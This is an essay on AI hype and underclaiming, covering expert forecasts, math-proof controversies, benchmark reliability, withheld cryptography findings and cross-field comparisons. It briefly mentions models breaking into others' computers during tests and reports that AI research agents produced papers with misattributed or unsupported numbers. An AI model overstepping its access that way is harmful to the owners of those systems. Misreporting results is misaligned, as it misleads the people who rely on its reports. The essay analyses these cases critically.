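In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a large panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and skilled forecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Bazir reports 20% for 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4% a year, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved roughly one year later. One panellist supported a low forecast by quoting the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

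Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, so this case alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. But forecasts about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level math problems, missed in the same direction. When Epoch AI launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. On Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market, traders at one point gave a 57% chance that the best score by the end of 2026 would be between 60% and 80%, and only a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

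Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored a wider set of forecasts over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He finds that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given a good forecast. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result supports his earlier view, but he also reports that his own forecasts were too low.

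These misses are correlated. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science can all fail together, so twenty wrong answers may reflect one mistake about the overall trend. Forecasters also don't underestimate progress in every technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in an earlier tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

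Some predictions about AI were also too bold. A Metaculus question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, resolved as "No". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. These were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which favours overstatement, and five are too few to show much about forecasts in general. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss, so the two sets of results are compatible.

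In the nine months to spring 2026, the same panel of forecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Gebru and Bender on the summer of 2026

Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent AI research institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are two of the best-known critics of AI companies. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published in September, Gebru and Bender (2026) wrote that companies had spent months showing off mathematical breakthroughs and models that find security flaws, while the media repeated the companies' language. They argued that when experts looked closely, the hacking incidents were due to poor security and the mathematics was less novel than it seemed. They also objected to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts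 responsibility from the company to its product.

The objection that a result isn't new can mean that the theorem had already been proved, that its proof uses old methods, or that it relies on years of work by other people. The first objection applied to the Erdős announcement of 2025. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute of the third kind, over a proposed solution that OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours after extensive earlier research by humans.

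Gebru and Bender therefore had a point about some results, but their claim was already too broad in September. Quanta Magazine had reported in August that the unit distance result used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

The October results fit their description even less well. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that "no one ever imagined" proving the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis without also proving the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who saw "nothing much" original in that result, and the paper presenting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in what he called "deeply creative"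 solutions to two very different problems. He also recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. Much human mathematics would also count as unoriginal if reusing known methods were enough to make a proof unoriginal.

Given the results from October, anyone who now repeats the September article's point about novelty without qualification is underclaiming. The article came out before those results, so they can't show that it ignored the evidence. Bender objects more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. She may be right, but a proof that passes in Lean is correct whatever people call the software that found it.

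The argument that companies are responsible for what their models do doesn't depend on how capable the models are, though it matters more for more capable ones. If a company's model breaks into someone else's computers during a test, the company chose to run the test and built the safeguards that failed. Gebru wants companies to be liable under existing laws. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she described their approach to regulation as "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

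One can accept this and still accept the mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls for holding the companies' "feet to the fire", but defends the October results as real progress even though he knows of no direct practical use for them. A company can also truthfully report that a model did something its developers didn't intend, as long as it doesn't use this as an excuse.

### Why old failures keep being cited

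In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued that language-processing researchers often understate what their best systems can do, frequently because they want to counter hype. These researchers may test an old or weak model and write as if the result applied to all models, or cite a failure that newer models have largely overcome.

One of his examples is a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. This was a good study with a fair conclusion about those systems. But later papers kept citing it as evidence about the current state of the field, even though newer systems did much better on the same test.

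Bowman thought underclaiming does practical harm. Researchers who are wrong about what AI can't do lose credibility when they warn about real faults, such as bias in software that screens job applicants. People who believe the technology is weak also have little reason to prepare for a more powerful version. Intemann's question about the harm each kind of error does therefore applies to pessimistic claims too.

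Reports of AI failures can outlast the failures themselves for ordinary reasons. A company can release a better model in less time than it takes to write and review a paper. Authors copy references from one another and tend to drop the model's name, so "this 2023 model multiplied badly" becomes "language models can't multiply". Repeating the experiment takes time and money and earns little credit if the failure has gone away. Sceptical readers may also check claims of success more carefully than claims of failure. djbinder recalls that people were mocking the leading models for their multiplication only a few years before such models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

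The Erdős episode could easily become another example. Although it was good evidence about an announcement in October 2025, it is very poor evidence of what AI can do in mathematics today. Some old weaknesses remain, so a writer who cites one should retest it on a current model or at least give the model's name and the date.

### Best performance and reliability

Current models also fail at easy tasks, so both sides can cite accurate results. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

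A modest error rate can produce such a gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97^5). A newspaper could report either that AI answers 97% of everyday questions correctly or that the best models are unreliable on one easy question in seven.

The second headline would need a caveat, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and models should fail less often on ordinary easy questions. The results also don't show that the models reason badly, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

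Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst. Which one matters depends on whether someone can easily check the answers. Mathematicians with a proof checker can discard nine failed attempts and keep the tenth, but a pharmacist who asks a model to read a label needs it to be right every time.

### Disputes about capability and disputes about effects

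Two statements from 10 November 2026 differ much more on the consequences of AI than on its progress so far. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

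In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of change to depend mostly on people and organisations, so they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

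Part of this disagreement is about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The 2026 proofs belong to the first group. In the Epoch AI study, two models failed to match a recent training method devised by humans, which suggests that success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to research. The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked by the end of 2027.

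The other part is about AI's effects, and a better benchmark score won't settle it. Mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that acknowledgements of AI use rose from 4% of mathematics preprints in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some authors may just have become more willing to admit using it. But a mathematician can start using a model on her own, while a hospital has to deal with regulators, insurers and staff. The claim that organisations determine how quickly AI has an effect also needs a deadline and a measure, such as how many hospitals let AI make a given decision by 2030. Otherwise, its supporters could explain away any delay or sudden change.

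People also mix the two questions when they argue about security. *Against credulous AI hype* criticises commentators who thought that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, would make future AI systems harder to restrain. It argues that people with better tools for finding flaws should be better at restraining those systems. Both sides can agree on how many flaws the model finds and still disagree about who benefits.

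### Claims with secret evidence

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

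Outsiders can't check any of this themselves. AIAIAI.FYI labelled an earlier report of an unpublished AI discovery a "rumor", which was sensible at the time. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has since confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, though the agency saw no immediate threat.

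The agency's confirmation is considerably better evidence than the companies' word, because the agency has no AI model to sell. It is still weaker than a published proof, because US officials had briefed the agency and the public doesn't know how much of the mathematics the agency checked independently. The companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which is consistent with taking the weaknesses seriously.

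A headline saying that AI has broken the internet's encryption would overstate this evidence. But the evidence doesn't support dismissing the whole announcement as marketing either, because a government agency confirmed it. The problem could be more severe or less severe than announced, since outsiders can't test the claims or the reassurance.

Google's researchers faced the same problem with their quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, and used a zero-knowledge proof to support part of their claim without revealing the method. Outsiders might set AI companies a challenge, such as a message to decrypt, and the companies would publish only the answer. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack were already practical, not if the weakness just somewhat reduced the computation needed in theory.

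## Which lessons from other fields apply to AI?

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would help to overcome disease and poverty, but warned that it could also "amplify and enhance our destructive side". Science Media Centre España's *How to spot hype in a scientific field* notes that the passage reads as if it were about AI. Nanotechnology has since proved useful in more modest ways. AI will not necessarily turn out the same, because the two fields may differ in relevant ways.

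### The case for comparing fields

Cancer specialists, quantum physicists and AI researchers all compete for grants and attention, so a remedy for overstatement that works in one field may well work in another. Science Media Centre España gives journalists one checklist for subjects as different as the microbiome and nuclear fusion. The centre advises them to look for well-established results, find out who profits, and check whether earlier promises came true.

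Comparing fields also tests the methods used to measure hype. When surgeons applied the NIH word list to their own abstracts, it flagged technical terms such as "systematic review" as hype, a weakness that had been easier to miss in grant applications. Comparison is also the only way to tell whether a field is unusual. Reading only AI announcements, for example, can't show whether AI companies exaggerate more than drug companies do.

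Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, gives another reason. She is a social scientist who studies digital technology, and she kept repeating the same criticisms of "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins", all similar ideas for putting sensors across a city. Each new name helped promoters escape the old criticisms and start a new round of publicity. People who remember the earlier versions are harder to fool.

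Lessons can also go from AI to other fields. In *We Need to Disentangle Hype from AI and Quantum Computing* (March 2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson warn quantum companies about "AI-washing" cases, in which US regulators and investors have pursued companies over false or unsupported claims about AI. They expect similar cases over "quantum AI", the use of quantum computers to run AI systems, which is still at the research stage. They advise companies to make only those marketing claims that the evidence supports.

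The advice is sound, but most of Tobey and colleagues' examples are of fraud. One is a fake trading platform called Quantum AI, which swindlers advertised with faked videos of celebrities. Another is a health product that supposedly "uses quantum theory technology". Such cases show that swindlers borrow impressive words, as they were already doing with quantum physics in 1998, but they are weak evidence of how often real quantum companies overstate their results. Tobey and colleagues are also lawyers at DLA Piper, a firm that advises companies on these risks.

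### Hype Studies

Some researchers now treat hype as a subject in its own right and call their work Hype Studies. The group formed at a 2024 conference where the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves and Vassilis Galanos had organised a double panel. In *Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos and Belsunces (2025) still described the field's "absence of a unified approach" as a challenge.

The group held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. According to Human-IST's *First Hype Studies Conference* (2025), it had more than 400 registered participants and 80 presentations, on topics from quantum technology to K-pop fans. In February 2026, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and 19 colleagues published a position paper, *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*. They argue that hype is "not mere exaggeration or distortion", because it also shapes which futures people can imagine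 and get funding for. They want to study it with methods ranging from fieldwork and computer analysis to art. Members of the group have also made a free online course for journalists and students, which Human-IST's *Hype Literacy Toolkit* (2026) announced in April.

In an interview in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), the group's co-founder Jascha Bareis said he would like to create a "hype observatory" that would spot unfounded expectations early and warn policymakers about them.

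This work is most useful for asking who promotes a technology, who repeats the promises and who benefits. A sociologist can trace how a promise attracted money without knowing whether it will come true, but an observatory that issued warnings would have to judge the claims themselves. *Can't stop the hype* (Kotliar, 2025) comes closer to doing so by asking what happens in the "revolutions" that AI supposedly causes. It distinguishes five types of AI hype and recommends studying them through fieldwork and other empirical research.

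### Medicine, quantum technology and AI

| | Medicine | Quantum technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon can people check a claim? | Often after years, when a larger trial ends | Soon for a calculation, but decades for some forecasts | At once for a machine-checked proof, but years for effects on society |
| Who holds the evidence? | Companies and researchers, but regulators can demand it | The few laboratories with the machines, though anyone can check a published algorithm | Companies, though anyone can test a released model |
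| Are products in use? | Yes, usually after approval | Few, and the computers mainly serve research | Yes, widely |
| How fast do results date? | Slowly, since a drug stays the same | Within days or years, as rival methods improve | Within months, as new models replace old ones |
| Is there an agreed main outcome? | Usually, and researchers name it before the trial | For some tasks, such as breaking RSA-2048 | For proofs, but elsewhere researchers choose among many benchmarks |

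AI differs most from medicine in how quickly its results become outdated. A doctor can rely on a ten-year-old trial of a drug that patients still take, but hardly anyone may still use a language model ten months after it was tested. Medical researchers often wait for several trials and then combine them. An AI researcher who did this might finish after the models had disappeared.

Evidence is also harder to access in AI than in medicine. A drug company must show regulators its trial data before it can sell a treatment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers can't know what an evaluator without such an agreement would have written.

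### Lessons that probably carry over

Researchers in all three fields have produced impressive results by comparing something new with a poor alternative, or with none. The first stroke trial had no untreated patients, Google compared its quantum processor with a slow way of using a supercomputer, and many AI papers on fluid equations used inefficient standard programs as the comparison. Anyone who claims an improvement, in any field, should name the strongest rival method.

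Claims that an AI model worked alone need extra caution. *Q* (2026), a research note on how much AI has sped up discovery, points out that a simple prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. For example, the person who asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis was an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician. This is good evidence that the prompt contained no secret mathematical advice, but it doesn't show what the same model would have achieved without the specialists who trained it.

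Fixing the main outcome in advance may be even more useful in AI than in medicine, because running another test is so cheap. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck. If the developers try 20 independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Naming one benchmark beforehand reduces this to 5%. Companies could still report unexpected abilities, since models sometimes turn out to be good at things nobody planned to test. Drug trials produce surprises too, and researchers can report them as secondary outcomes that need another test. An AI company could follow the same rule, rather than presenting an unexpected ability as the result it had set out to get.

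The third lesson is to distinguish a technical milestone from a practical use. Researchers can find a way to measure electrons in a wire without having built a quantum computer, and a model can score well on medical questions without making a hospital safer. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Wells Stringham (2026), who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, describes the same confusion among buyers, with executives hurrying to hand out chatbot licences as if access alone would transform their businesses. The distinction matters less in pure mathematics, where a correct proof is usually the goal.

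### Lessons that may not

Tests of Gartner's hype cycle give little reason to expect the full sequence of boom, collapse and recovery from any particular technology. Many people nonetheless infer from earlier technologies that a collapse must follow a peak. Stringham uses the hype cycle to explain the mood among investors in November 2026, when a record net 38% of fund managers told Bank of America that companies were investing too much in AI. (The net figure subtracts those who said too little.) He sensibly adds that AI is many tools, each at a different stage.

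A fall in share prices also does not mean that the technology has failed. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, argues that AI shares were falling because spending on data centres had become unsustainable, while AI's abilities were improving quickly. Cahn invests in young companies, so he has an interest in the claim about AI's abilities, but the two claims are compatible. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres and earns only $2 billion a year from them, its shareholders lose money even if its AI does everything the company promised.

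The claim that applications are always far off is equally doubtful. Speech recognition is the best example in its favor. The speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that every year for decades, he and his colleagues said natural conversation with machines was "a few years away". Bill Gates publicly forecast that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015, though his later forecasts did not always give later dates. It took much longer and required a completely different technology.

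People can try many AI applications today, so past delays are much weaker evidence than a test of the current product. Someone who had learned from past delays to distrust every short deadline would have been right about speech recognition for many years and then wrong about language models. Quantum computing may still deserve that distrust, because its most valuable uses need machines that nobody has built.

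The last doubtful lesson is that one hype lexicon suits every field. Computer science ranked first in the count of promotional words by Cunningham and colleagues, but their list was made for medical grant applications and includes "efficient", "robust" and "key". These words also have technical meanings in computer science, where an efficient algorithm needs few steps, a robust one tolerates errors, and a key decrypts a message.

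Such differences could reverse a ranking. Suppose computer scientists use 100 listed words per 10,000, of which 40% are promotional, while business researchers use 80, of which 60% are promotional. Computer science has the higher count, but business has more promotional words (48 versus 40). Researchers could correct for this by having people from each field read a sample of the sentences. Changes within one field are safer to interpret, as long as its words keep roughly the same meanings.

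### Models as authors and judges

Researchers have studied hype mostly as something people write for other people, but in AI research, models now do some of the writing and some of the judging. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined statements about AI use for 160 papers and found none that reported no AI use. In 24 papers, AI had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. In another 37, it had supplied ideas or analysis that the authors then acted on. Some statements were vague, and the papers may not represent science as a whole.

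AI agents also make a kind of error that the usual methods would miss. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check by an AI judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers came from a different experiment, measure or run in the agent's files, although people tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

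A program that only checks whether each number appears in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding words fit the source. It certified 85 claims, and people agreed with 78 of them. But it could certify only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also correct. The 21 passes are also uncertain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

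Wording can influence an AI judge even when the results stay the same. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 ICLR papers in a confident and a cautious style, then asked six other models to review both versions. Every reviewer gave the higher score to the confident version more often, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and the reverse for 2.8%.

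Macharla Vasu and colleagues' results are better evidence that AI reviewers give lower scores for heavy hedging than that they "systematically reward confident rhetoric", as the team concludes. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions were far from normal scientific prose, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. With nine times as many hedges, they also didn't make quite the same claims.

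Liao and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this, since their AI reviewers scored a paper lower after the researchers removed its added qualifications. Perhaps a specific caveat, such as a named limit of the experiment, raises a model's score, while a vague "appears to" lowers it. People can also object to excessive caution. When scientists reviewed the two agent-written papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, one complained that the prose was "heavily hedged", often so much that it obscured what the agent had done.

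This matters for measuring hype because several newer methods, including that of Qiu and colleagues, use models as judges. Authors may also keep revising their papers until an AI reviewer rates them highly, and so delete hedges that the evidence required. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should first give it the same results written in several styles and check whether its verdict changes.

### Three objections

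It makes more sense to compare similar kinds of claim across fields, such as forecasts with forecasts, than to compare whole fields. The table shows large differences between fields, which are a good reason to reject general rules such as "applications take decades". Claims within a field can differ just as much. A machine-checked proof and a forecast that AI will transform hospitals are both claims about AI, but the forecast has more in common with a forecast about personalised medicine.

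Another objection is that judgments of hype depend on values. Green (2026) takes this furthest in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, arguing that AI hype is a problem because it concentrates power and money in the AI industry and reduces democratic control, "not because it misdescribes AI". He recommends challenging the legitimacy of the people who spread hype rather than teaching the public more about AI.

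It is better to discuss accuracy and power separately, because a true claim can concentrate power just as effectively as a false one. For example, a company that proves a famous theorem may attract investors with an accurate announcement. If "hype" includes that announcement, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to believe. Green may still be right about power, and a study could examine where the money and contracts go.

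Even judgments of accuracy depend on how much evidence the judge requires for a claim, so researchers should compare the fields under both a strict and a lenient standard. If one field overstates more under both, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of standard.

The most serious objection for AI is that "hype" can become a way to dismiss true claims. When Hendrix asked his guests which narratives they considered especially harmful, the journalist Marché Arends, an associate of the Hype Studies group, named the ideas that superintelligence exists and that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, "is a real thing". She reasonably wanted reporters to question such claims, but calling them harmful does not show that they are false. Forecasts of very capable AI have also become harder to dismiss since that interview in March 2026.

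Hendrix then asked how Hype Studies keeps up with real advances. Bareis answered that people should first ask what problem AI is supposed to solve, and Arends asked what harm it does to the workers who train it. Both questions are important, but neither Bareis nor Arends said how the field would notice that a bold claim had come true.

In a similar example from quantum technology, Löffler and colleagues cite Mehnert's suggestion that the "alarmist" expectation of quantum computers breaking cryptography could steer funding towards new kinds of encryption. It could, but that would be a sensible use of the money if the danger is real, and estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA have fallen sharply. Science Media Centre España warns journalists against repeating press releases uncritically and against doubting so much that they reject all progress.

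A hype observatory could guard against the second error by publishing its warnings with dates and probabilities, then counting the true claims it dismissed as well as the false ones it caught. If it counted only the false ones, it could call everything hype and appear to have a perfect record.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would need matched samples of claims to find out whether AI is more hyped than medicine or quantum technology. They could draw press releases at random from the same years and match them by type of organisation and by whether they report a result or make a forecast. Comparing a chief executive's speech about AI with the abstract of a drug trial would mainly measure the difference between speeches and abstracts. The sample should also include statements about what a technology can't do, since promises alone would contain hardly any underclaiming.

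The researchers would then record the evidence that existed when each claim appeared. Specialists would read it without knowing what happened later and, where possible, who made the claim. They would rate the claim's wording as too strong, fair or too weak. For AI, the record has to include the exact model and the test settings, because a later reader may not be able to run the old model.

Forecasts need to be checked on fixed dates. Gates's predictions about speech recognition were wrong at each of his deadlines, but a critic who checked only in 2026 might call him farsighted. Checking every forecast after, say, two, five and ten years would prevent researchers from choosing the most flattering or embarrassing moment. Forecasts also need a test for whether they came true. In a recording that Hendrix played, Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any human" by the end of the year or the next.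 That prediction has a deadline, but without a test for "smarter than any human", people could still disagree about whether it had come true.

If forecasters give probabilities, researchers can score them with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that fails gets 0.81, and so does one who gives 10% to something that happens. Lower scores are better. The score treats excessive optimism and excessive pessimism equally, but it doesn't show which of them occurred, so researchers also have to count the two kinds of error separately.

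Suppose reviewers find that 30 of every 100 claims in field A are too strong and 10 are too weak, while in field B 20 are too strong and 30 are too weak. Field A would look worse in a study that counted only hype. But field B has more errors, 50 per 100 claims against 40, and its readers would more often underestimate the results.

If 30% of claims were too strong in one field and 40% in another, a study would need about 350 claims from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many of the claims came from the same few companies, because announcements by one press office are not independent evidence about a field.
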